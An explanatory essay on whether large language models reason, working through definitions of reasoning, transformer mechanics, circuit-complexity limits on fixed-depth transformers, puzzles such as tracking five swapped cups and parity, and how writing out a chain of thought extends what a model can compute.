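# Whether large language models can reason, or only apply learned templates, and what the fixed depth of transformers implies

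## What does it mean to say that a language model reasons?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next given the words so far. In this way it answers questions, writes software and works through mathematics. Since 2024 developers have also offered "reasoning models", which write out extended working before they answer. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether any of these programs reason or whether they only apply procedures learned from their training text.

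Both camps can cite recent results. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on simple puzzles once they grow long enough. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. In a July 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the journalist John Pavlus compared such results and asked how both could be true.

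It is hard to say whether language models reason, partly because people use the word "reason" for at least three different things. Telling them apart requires a little knowledge of how a language model works.

### How a transformer produces text

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a weight for each earlier token and blends in those tokens' information in proportion to the weights. At the word "it" in "the cat sat down because it was tired", much of the weight might fall on "cat". A small network then transforms the list at each position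 separately, and the result goes to the next layer. After the final layer, the program turns the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. The program picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the model. The text "2 + 2 =" and the statement of an unsolved conjecture therefore pass through the same number of layers before the model produces the next token.

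Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, condenses all this into one expression, κ(y | x), the probability that the model continues the context x with the token y. He also gives a small example of what feeding tokens back involves. Suppose "sat" is the most probable continuation of "The cat", and the program always takes the most probable token. Then the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to exactly the same text. The model keeps no private record of having chosen "sat" itself. (Programs do store intermediate results between passes to save time, but they could recompute every one of them from the text.)

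Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of human writing, and its weights are adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay from the days of GPT-4, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes two ways of prompting such models. When researchers at Google put a worked solution into the prompt, the model wrote out similar steps for a new problem and got many more answers right. A second group got a large improvement by adding only "Let's think step by step". The intermediate text is called the chain of thought. Each step, once written, becomes part of the input for every later pass, so the answer can depend on it.

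Reasoning models do this without prompting, because developers train them further. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and produces several attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program checks the answers, and training then updates the weights to make the attempts that ended correctly more probable and the others less so. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it usually doesn't grade the intermediate steps. The chains can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens for some problems, according to a column Mitchell wrote for *Science*, quoted in the blog post *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025).

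### Three meanings of one word

In the least demanding sense of the word, which can be called reasoning as outcome, a system reasons if it correctly answers questions that call for more than one inference. A model that receives 4,837 + 2,986 and answers 7,823 meets this definition, because anyone who starts from the digits needs several inferences to reach the sum. A printed table that happened to contain the sum would also count as reasoning in this sense.

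Reasoning as process means getting an answer by a chain of steps in which each uses the result of the one before. A schoolchild does this when she adds two numbers column by column. Seven and six make 13, so she writes 3 and carries 1. Three, eight and the carried 1 make 12, and she continues to the left in the same way. She cannot finish a column until she has the carry from the previous one.

Reasoning as transfer means managing this on problems unlike the ones in training. If a teacher switches to base 8, where seven plus six is written "15", a child who learned column addition by rote may be lost, but one who knows the reason for carrying will probably catch on in a few minutes.

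So the table produces the outcome without going through the process, and the rote learner follows the process but can't transfer it far. Published definitions differ in which of these three they emphasize. Pavlus, writing in Quanta, defines reasoning by its process, as reaching a sound conclusion through linked steps that follow logically from one another, and doesn't require the problem to be new. Mitchell calls reasoning an umbrella term for deduction, induction, analogy, common sense and other systematic methods. She notes that it often involves several steps of inference, but she emphasizes abstraction most. Her example is a case of transfer, since someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, not only 23 + 37, and can soon do it in another number base.

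*Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophy paper, sets a deliberately low standard for reasoning, which is to regularly make reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the domains in which people reason. Large language models meet this standard, and the paper treats this as uncontroversial. The standard measures outcomes, and although breadth across domains is impressive, a model whose training text covered all those domains could achieve it without transferring what it learned in one domain to another.

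Some definitions fit none of the three. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes reasoning as T, A = M(x, C), where a model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces intermediate text T and an answer A. The formula doesn't require A to depend on T, or either of them to be correct. Højer objects that "reasoning" in the technical literature has come to describe the format of a model's output, while the definitions researchers cite still refer to logical and systematic thinking. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead combines coherent chains of inference, multi-step solutions, and generalization across contexts in one definition. Because these definitions are so loose, two researchers can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it reasons.

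### Is imitated reasoning still reasoning?

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that language models can reason. In their view, reasoning models have disproved, for many tasks, the older assumption that reasoning requires a grasp of concepts and the manipulation of symbols that stand for them. The models imitate a person thinking aloud. They try an approach, catch some of their own errors in the text and continue from there. Kempt and Lavie argue that if reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, it can be purely behavioural, and a good enough simulation of the process is itself reasoning. Children also learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and adults use shortcuts they could not justify.

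They concede that simulated reasoning lacks common sense and any grounding in experience of the world, that it is brittle, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They also do not treat the chain of thought as a report of underlying symbolic reasoning, which they consider possible but, in many cases, implausible. Their definition is the weak part of their argument, because the phrase about one's "own intellectual capacity" has to exclude the printed table of sums, and a sceptic will ask why it does not also exclude the language model.

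*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) takes a sceptical view of abduction in language models. Abduction is the inference from an effect to its probable cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In the paper's imagined example, a user asks a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery and thick engine oil, then picks the battery "based on your description", although the user described nothing beyond the cold. On their account, the model has reproduced the way a helpful mechanic talks. It predicts words, such as "fire" after "smoke", rather than inferring a cause in the world as a person who sees smoke does.

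Some skeptics acknowledge that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests, but argue that a model may have met many similar problems in training. It would then be like a student who has seen so many worked solutions that he can match a new question to an old one, but who stumbles when the question has a twist. This explanation predicts that models will do worse on altered problems, which experiments can check. The skeptics also argue that a text predictor has no access to truth or meaning, and no test score could change the mind of someone who relies on that argument.

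The fact that a language model predicts tokens does not show that it doesn't reason. If the sum "4,837 + 2,986 =" never occurred in the training text, the best available way to predict what follows is to add. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), quotes a general form of this argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that predicting the next token well requires understanding whatever produced it. That is too strong, since a predictor can do well on most text by using shallow regularities. But the argument does show that the training objective does not determine which computation the trained network performs.

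Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, are more specific than most sceptics about what would change their view. They say true reasoning combines known concepts in new ways, handles abstract variables however a problem is worded, understands causes, stays logically consistent, and carries over to problems with a different structure from those in training. They hold that a chain of thought only constrains a model to imitate the form of such reasoning. They predict that a model which adds three-digit numbers by writing out the carries would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar symbol system, but they ran no experiment. Such an experiment would be a fair test of transfer if it supplied some examples or rules, since neither a person nor a model could add in unknown symbols without them.

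Højer proposes a way to measure part of this. The first measure compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after a change that leaves a problem's logic intact, such as renaming the people in it. The score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a model gives "7" a probability of 0.95 and "8" a probability of 0.05 before the renaming, and 0.80 and 0.20 after it, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. A perfectly stable model would score zero. The second measure is how far the model's probability for the valid conclusion of a rule of logic falls short of 1.

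Højer would not call even a model with excellent scores a reasoner. He would call what it does "inference", in the statistician's sense, because training never enforces the stability, which comes only from regularities in the data. He supports this by describing the model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state are fixed and depend only on the present state (here, the text in the context window). This part of the argument is less persuasive than the measures. A laptop running a program for logical proofs also has finitely many states and moves between them by fixed rules, and that description alone doesn't show how good its logic is.

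Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University judge reasoning by its process, as it appears in the written text. They ask whether the prompt and the intermediate tokens lead to the solution in some logical way. To test this, they trained transformers on mazes together with the step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check the steps the models later wrote. The validity of the steps was only loosely related to the correctness of the solutions. This counts against reading the chain of thought as an account of how the model got its answer, but it leaves open whether the layers carry out some orderly process that the text does not show.

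Lambert judges reasoning by its outcome. He grants that a chain that merely looks like thought proves nothing, but he counts the use of such chains to solve real tasks as evidence of reasoning, and he argues that individual failures cannot prove its absence. He is right about failures, since one lost chess game does not show that a player cannot play. But failures matter much more to someone who wants to rely on the system. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever that is called. Mitchell also told Quanta that she wants the right answer for the right reason, because that would justify trust where nobody can easily check the result.

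### What a network could compute and what training finds

People often conflate two arguments for doubting that language models reason. The first, which bears on reasoning as process, is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another before the model must emit a token. The second, which bears mainly on transfer, is that training may have given the model a large stock of solution templates, procedures learned from examples that it fills in with the details of a new problem.

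Neural network theorists distinguish between expressivity, which is what a network could compute under some setting of its weights, and learnability, which is what settings training finds.

Suppose some setting of a transformer's weights would let it add any two ten-digit numbers correctly. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, far more than any training text could contain, so training has to find the method from a tiny sample. If the sample consists mostly of short sums and round numbers, training may settle on different weights that handle those well but fail on 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry runs through every column.

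A mistake that comes from what a model learned looks the same as one that its architecture forces, but the pattern of mistakes can reveal the cause. Mitchell reports a study by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that some GPT-type models did much better at arithmetic with numbers that occurred often in their training text than with rarer ones. This gap points to learning as the cause. A sum takes no more steps when its numbers are rare, so a shortage of layers would not produce the gap by itself.

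Unlike an experiment, a proof that no setting of the weights can solve a task in one forward pass applies to every transformer of that kind, however it was trained. But a proof that some setting can solve the task doesn't show that training will find that setting. Højer relies on this distinction. He accepts the theoretical result that writing out a chain of thought makes transformers strictly more expressive, but replies that the model still only learned to produce the most likely next token. This reply applies better to base models than to reasoning models, which are trained further with rewards for correct answers.

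Experiments can test whether a model fails because of its architecture or its training by holding the architecture fixed and changing the training. If the same network learns ten-digit addition from better-chosen examples, its layers did not cause the earlier failure. If it keeps failing, the cause remains uncertain, because there may be weights that work but that training has not found.

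## How much can a fixed number of layers compute in one pass?

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor G. Lunt (2025) infers that such a model can't solve problems that need more than 96 steps per token. He writes that it might complete "23 + 15 =", but not a sentence giving the stopping time of 27 in the Collatz conjecture, unless it has memorized the answer.

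A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number and follows two rules: halve an even number, and triple an odd number and add 1. From 27 the sequence runs 82, 41, 124, 62, 31 and so on, climbs as high as 9,232, and reaches 1 after 111 steps. (Strictly, mathematicians use "stopping time" for the number of steps until the sequence first drops below its starting value. For 27 that number happens to be exactly 96, so Lunt's example needs the longer count.)

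The conclusion that 111 steps are too many for 96 layers assumes that a layer performs one step and that there is no quicker way through the sequence than following the definition. The second assumption is false, because four steps always turn a number of the form 4a + 3 into 9a + 8. Since 27 is 4 × 6 + 3, a program can jump straight to 9 × 6 + 8 = 62 and skip 82, 41 and 124. Similar formulas cover longer stretches, but the number of separate cases doubles with each additional halving that a formula covers.

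GPT-3 may still have been unable to answer Lunt's question, but we can't infer how many layers a problem needs from the number of steps in the usual recipe. That depends on how far the chain of steps can be compressed, a question complexity theorists studied long before transformers existed.

### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. It takes bits as input, each gate computes one bit from the bits that reach it, and the last gate's bit is the output. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, some circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at once, so depth measures how long the computation takes on unlimited parallel hardware.

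Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a method that works for every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC0 as the class of problems that such a family can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the depth stays the same for all input lengths and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The class NC1 lets the depth grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, but its gates are weaker, and each takes only a bounded number of inputs, such as two. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true.

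Constant depth is enough to add two numbers, even though carries seem to make each column depend on the one to its right. A circuit can work out every carry directly, because a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. The circuit can check this condition for all columns at once, so even 9,999,999,999 + 1 needs no more depth than a sum with no carries.

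Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, whatever its weights. Their main assumption is that every number inside the model has on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input. With 1,000 tokens, for instance, the numbers might have 20 bits. A 20-bit number has only about a million possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table that has one gate per value. Such a table has depth 3, and its size grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

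The rest of the proof rebuilds a transformer layer from these tables. One set of tables computes the raw attention scores for every pair of positions in parallel. Attention then has to add up n numbers, which majority gates can do at constant depth. More tables scale the results by the attention weights and compute the small network at each position. If the adding circuit has depth s, one layer has depth 9 + 2s, and a model with d layers has a total depth of 3 + (9 + 2s)d. For 96 layers, that is 867 + 192s. This depth doesn't depend on n, so it is the same for ten tokens as for ten million.

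This limit depends on how precise the model's numbers are assumed to be. Unlimited precision would make transformers considerably more powerful, because each number could carry unlimited information, but no computer stores such numbers. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, the limit tightens to AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so log precision is a somewhat generous idealization.

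Another condition is uniformity, which requires that one simple procedure can construct the circuits for all input lengths. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, give an example of what goes wrong without it. The circuit for inputs of length N could output 1 if the Nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program can decide this for every N, but each circuit is trivial because its answer is built in.

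Most importantly for Lunt's argument, the theorem concerns whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly on every input as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer might solve a problem outside TC0 on short inputs. They also exclude models that read back their own output, so the theorem applies to a single pass, not to a chain of thought.

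Making a transformer wider, by lengthening its internal lists of numbers, doesn't remove the limit. Svete and colleagues studied transformers that receive the input followed by a long run of filler symbols, such as dots, which give them more positions to work in. With log precision, these padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, whatever their width and whichever of the common mathematical models of attention is used. The problems they can solve do depend on their precision and depth.

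### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, then 2 and 1. The puzzle is to work out where each cup ends up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a version with balls to represent a task language models face constantly, that of keeping track of a changing situation. The same structure appears when characters in a story trade possessions or when a program swaps its variables.

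Carrying out eight swaps in order takes eight steps. But one can also combine swaps before moving any cup. The first two swaps above send the cup in position 1 to position 5, the cup in 5 to 3 and the cup in 3 to 1. The next two send the cup in 4 to 1, the cup in 1 to 2 and the cup in 2 to 4. A second person can work out this rearrangement without knowing the result of the first two swaps. Combining the two rearrangements gives the effect of all four swaps: 1 goes to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 2, 4 to 1 and 5 to 3.

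Each round combines the swaps in pairs and halves the list, so with enough helpers, eight swaps take three rounds, 1,024 take 10, and 1,048,576 take 20. A single table with 120 × 120 entries covers every combination in every round, because combining two rearrangements of five cups always gives another of the 120 possible rearrangements.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the puzzle in NC1. With majority gates, a circuit can solve the two-cup puzzle in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list, because it only has to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd or even. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that many other systems, including puzzles with three or four cups, break down into a fixed number of counters and simple memories, and that a transformer of constant depth can run all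 of these systems.

No constant-depth method is known for tracking five shuffled cups. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington proved that this problem is NC1-complete, which means that a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a cup puzzle. A constant-depth method for five cups would therefore work for everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the puzzle as a test case because it is NC1-complete, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to objects that move around in a video.

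Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The abstract of the 2024 paper is therefore too strong when it describes state-space models, a rival architecture with the same TC0 limit, as "provably unable" to follow chess moves in certain notation. The body of the paper states the condition. In fact, for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, it remains possible that the problem is in TC0 after all. (Some other lower bounds for transformers rest on the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a separate conjecture about how slow the best algorithms for certain logic puzzles must be. A disproof would undercut those bounds but leave the question about TC0 and NC1 open.)

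### How long before 96 layers run out?

If the conjecture is true, then for any given transformer there is some number of swaps beyond which it can't reliably track five cups in one pass. Whether this matters in practice depends on how large that number is.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can follow any system with a fixed, finite number of states through n updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. The cups are such a system. A list of 1,048,576 swaps takes 20 rounds, so 85 layers are enough. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens. Even if each swap took up just one token, a list that filled the whole input would take 11 rounds, and 49 layers would be enough, about half of what GPT-3 has. The theorem about TC0 therefore gives no reason to expect a 96-layer model to fail on any list of swaps that GPT-3 could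 read.

Turned around, the formula guarantees that 96 layers can handle about 3.5 million symbols. (The paper's introduction gives 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. Both are about twice what its own corollary guarantees, but the lesson is the same.)

This result is about expressivity, and it assumes idealized attention and hand-chosen weights. To find out what training achieves, the researchers trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. For each depth, they recorded how far into a sequence the best model stayed at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theory. The fitted line gives a length of about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Adding width helped less than adding depth. At 6 layers, making the model eight times as wide raised the length from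 about 9 rearrangements to about 30.

So training came close to the theoretical method on this task, at least in small models trained only on it. In the 2024 experiments, a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, learned the same task with a single layer, but it needs one step per symbol. A transformer replaces those steps with additional layers, each of which processes all the symbols in parallel, and this also makes it much faster to train.

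Chained lookups can also take fewer layers than steps. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, gave a transformer a jumbled list of number pairs, such as 27–35, 68–45 and 35–68, followed by a starting number. From 27, one step leads to 35 and two steps lead to 68. The slow method follows one link per layer. In the faster method, the first layer joins the two numbers of each pair, and every later layer joins pieces of chain that share a number, across the whole list at once. The pieces at least double and at most triple in length with each layer.

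From rules like these, Tian and colleagues calculate that a model with L layers can follow at least 2^(L−1) − 1 steps and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, depending on the order of the pairs. That is 3 to 4 steps for three layers and 511 to 9,841 for ten. In their main experiments, a three-layer model learned three-step chains with 99.6% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 46.1% for four steps and 25.1% for five. The three-step result required internal lists at least 512 numbers long; with 128 numbers, accuracy was 11.9%.

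The limits hold for models that follow these rules, and a trained model may work differently. The rules also let one position store any number of pieces, which is unrealistic, as the results for narrow models show. At 96 layers, the formulas give more steps than any model could have room for. Still, even the three-layer models did more than follow one link per layer. They used one layer to join the pairs and covered three steps with the other two.

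### Problems with no known shortcut

The cups allow a shortcut because they have few possible states. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and no table could list the combined effect of two steps on each one. The same difficulty limits the Collatz formulas, whose number of cases keeps doubling.

Suppose that every rule in a logical deduction has a single premise, as in "if A then B" and "if B then C". Finding out whether Z follows from A then means looking for a path from A to Z through a network of statements. Doubling works here too, since a path of length 8 consists of two paths of length 4 that meet in the middle. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for a network of n points, or 32 layers for 100 points. But it also needs n³ filler symbols, or a million for 100 points. Nobody has found a method that avoids the logarithm. *Transformers,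 parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a related problem in parallel computing. Every known method for solving that problem on sparse networks takes a number of rounds that grows with log n, and researchers now assume this is unavoidable when they prove other results.

When rules can have several premises, as in "if A and B and C, then D", a conclusion may depend on many others, each of which depends on others in turn, and joining pieces in the middle no longer works. Working out what follows from such rules is among the hardest problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, and so is evaluating an arbitrary circuit. If a widely believed conjecture is true, even a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can't solve either problem for inputs of every length.

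Lunt's argument is much stronger for problems like these. If a conclusion requires 200 such deductions, and none can be made without the ones before it, a 96-layer model will probably not reach it in one pass. Even here, no one has proved at what length a model of a given size must fail.

### Parity, where the obstacle is training

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The two-cup puzzle is the same problem, and so is working out whether a light switch is on after many flips. Transformers are notoriously bad at learning parity, and people sometimes cite this as proof that the architecture can't compute it.

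In 2020 the computational linguist Michael Hahn gave a proof of that kind for a different sort of transformer, one with hard attention, where each attention operation picks out a single position and ignores all others. He showed that such a transformer can't compute parity at every length. With a fixed number of layers, it can miss a bit somewhere in a long string, and missing even one bit can make its answer wrong.

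Actual language models use soft attention, which can spread its weight over many positions. If it spreads the weight evenly, it computes the average of the bits, and multiplying that by the length gives the number of 1s. The small network in the layer then only has to tell whether that number is odd or even. Liu and colleagues show that one layer is enough for strings of any given length, and David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer in 2022 that gets parity right for all lengths. Parity is also in TC0. For four bits, a circuit can check whether at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and at least 4 of them are 1. The number of 1s is odd if the first check succeeds and the second fails, or if the third succeeds and the fourth fails. Longer strings need more gates of this kind but no more depth.

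Such weights are hard to find by training. With 100 bits, the network must answer "even" when 50 are ones, an average of 0.50, and "odd" when 51 are ones, an average of 0.51. With 10,000 bits, changing one bit shifts the average by only 0.0001. Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that weights which make the answer depend on every bit are isolated, meaning that almost any small change to them spoils the result. Training therefore tends to produce functions that depend on fewer bits.

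Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn in training, on a wider range of tasks. Models trained in the ordinary way learned shallow shortcuts, often with very high accuracy, but did poorly on sequences unlike those in training, including sequences of other lengths.

A recent survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), correctly places transformers of limited precision within TC0, but then claims that such models are fundamentally limited in representing parity and majority, and that constant-depth models can't compute multi-digit addition. All three problems are in TC0, and majority is one of the gates that define it. Parity and majority are out of reach only under stricter assumptions, such as hard attention or precision that stays fixed as the input grows. Trained models do make mistakes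 on long sums, as the survey reports, but the TC0 theorem doesn't explain those mistakes.

### What large models manage without writing anything down

Large language models are surprisingly poor at chaining facts together, even though ten layers could in principle follow hundreds of links. A common test is the two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The model must get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, and answer immediately.

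*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) examined this in models that are now old. The researchers found that the models identified the person linking the two facts in early layers and began to retrieve the second fact only in later ones. By then, it seems, the computation had sometimes already passed the layers that store the second fact. To test this, the researchers took the model's internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and continued the computation from there. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such insertion produced the right answer. Counting any success among many attempts is generous, but the result suggests that those models often had both facts and ran out of suitable layers.

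This also helps explain why models do so much better in the lookup experiments. There, all the pairs are in the prompt, where any layer can read them, whereas the facts about Lennon are in the weights of particular layers, and a single pass goes through each layer once.

Newer models do better. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested models on questions such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) In a January 2026 post, he reported that without a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered about 10% of his two-hop questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. On four-hop questions, every model he tested scored at or near chance.

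He had also tested models on mathematics in the same way in December 2025. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition problems immediately, it solved about half of those that would take a typical entrant in a selective American school competition three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the number of minutes. Developers of the leading models no longer publish how many layers they have, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from greater depth and how much from better use of it.

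Greenblatt reports a finding consistent with the theory. When he put meaningless filler, such as a run of counting numbers, between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's accuracy on a set of fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. The filler gave the model more positions to compute in parallel but no more layers, and Svete and colleagues showed that this kind of padding can't take a transformer beyond TC0. To go beyond TC0, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

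## Does writing out steps remove the limit?

Suppose the five cups carry the letters A to E, and someone writes out the whole row after every swap. Swapping positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, then 2 and 1 turns ABCDE into CBADE, then CBEDA, CDEBA and finally DCEBA. To write each new row, one needs only the previous row and the next swap.

A transformer can write out the row after each swap with a few layers. For each letter, it finds the current swap, works out which position in the previous row to copy from, and copies the letter. The number of layers stays the same however long the list is, but the text grows with the list. A list of 1,048,576 swaps takes more than five million letters, whereas the one-pass method took 85 layers and no written steps.

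Writing out steps helps because each written token is fed back into the first layer and passes through every layer again. Writing n tokens therefore multiplies the model's serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps it can run, by about n. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run such a chain through about 96,000 layers instead of 96.

### What the model keeps between tokens

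Lunt, who applied the 96-layer argument to GPT-3, also objects that a model's working memory is wiped after every token. If so, the model would have only the written steps to go on, and would have to work out again anything they leave out.

A pass can also use results that the model worked out at earlier tokens but never wrote down. In every layer, attention turns the list of numbers at each position into a key, which later positions use to find that position, and a value, which is what they take from it. The program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a pass at token 500 can use something the model worked out at token 20.

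Lunt has a point, because only layers above the one that produced a stored result can use it. If a result first appears in layer 60 at token 20, layers 61 to 96 can use it at every later token, but layers 1 to 60 never can. A chain of steps that runs through stored results therefore moves up the stack with each step and must end at layer 96. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that only a written token carries information from later layers back to earlier ones.

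A token can carry much less information than the model's internal list of numbers. One model in their paper has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so choosing a token conveys a little over 17 bits. Its internal list at each position has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits if each number takes 16. This hardly matters for the cups, because 7 bits can distinguish all 120 arrangements. But a program with 100 bits of memory needs at least six tokens to record its state, and each token requires another pass. The model can also write down only one continuation at a time, even if two seem equally promising.

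### How many steps are enough?

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with n, the length of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked this out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* for chains whose length grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, n itself, or a fixed power of n.

Logarithmic chains are short, perhaps 10 or 20 tokens for a problem of 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a problem for which such chains help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that they don't take a transformer with log precision beyond TC0, because there are so few possible chains that a circuit can test them all in parallel. If each of 10 tokens can be 0 or 1, for example, there are 1,024 chains. For each token in a chain, the circuit checks whether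 the model would have written it after the ones before. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer.

A transformer can follow any system with finitely many states, including the cups, if it writes a number of tokens proportional to n. It can determine whether a path connects two points in a network if the number of tokens grows as the square of n. If the number may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These include deductions from rules with several premises, for which nobody knows a low-depth method.

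To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal had transformers imitate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. A Turing machine can run any computer program, though often slowly.

The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. It never writes out the tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how it finds the symbol under the head. It adds up all the moves so far to get the head's current position, then looks for the last token at which the head was in that cell and reads the symbol written there.

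Adding up the moves is difficult because attention computes averages, and the same position can give different averages. If the head is four cells from the start, its average move is 0.4 after 10 steps but 0.1 after 40. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps, then scaling the pair to a fixed length. The pairs (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.025) point in the same direction, so they are identical after scaling, and no other cell gives the same result.

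The construction requires the precision of the model's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the chain. It also requires attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else, and layers that can rescale selected parts of their input, which is slightly more than standard layers can do. The upper limits on what a chain of a given length can achieve hold without the conditions on attention and rescaling.

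Li and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers that use a fixed number of bits for each number. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it with a number of tokens proportional to T. The transformer writes the gates' values one at a time, with each gate after the ones it depends on. However, the theorem allows a different model for every input length, and the circuit's wiring has to be built into the information about positions.

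They also trained small transformers on four tasks. The models could learn to add numbers and keep only the remainder, as on a clock face, without writing any steps. This task is in TC0. The other three tasks were finding the result of several rearrangements in a row, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. Without written steps, models had to be very deep to learn these tasks or could not learn them at all. With written steps, the models succeeded once they had a small minimum number of layers.

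A transformer that can write an unlimited number of tokens can simulate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs, which makes it Turing-complete. This result describes an idealized model, though it is often quoted as proof that language models can compute anything. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer's numbers need more bits as the chain of tokens grows, and a real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once.

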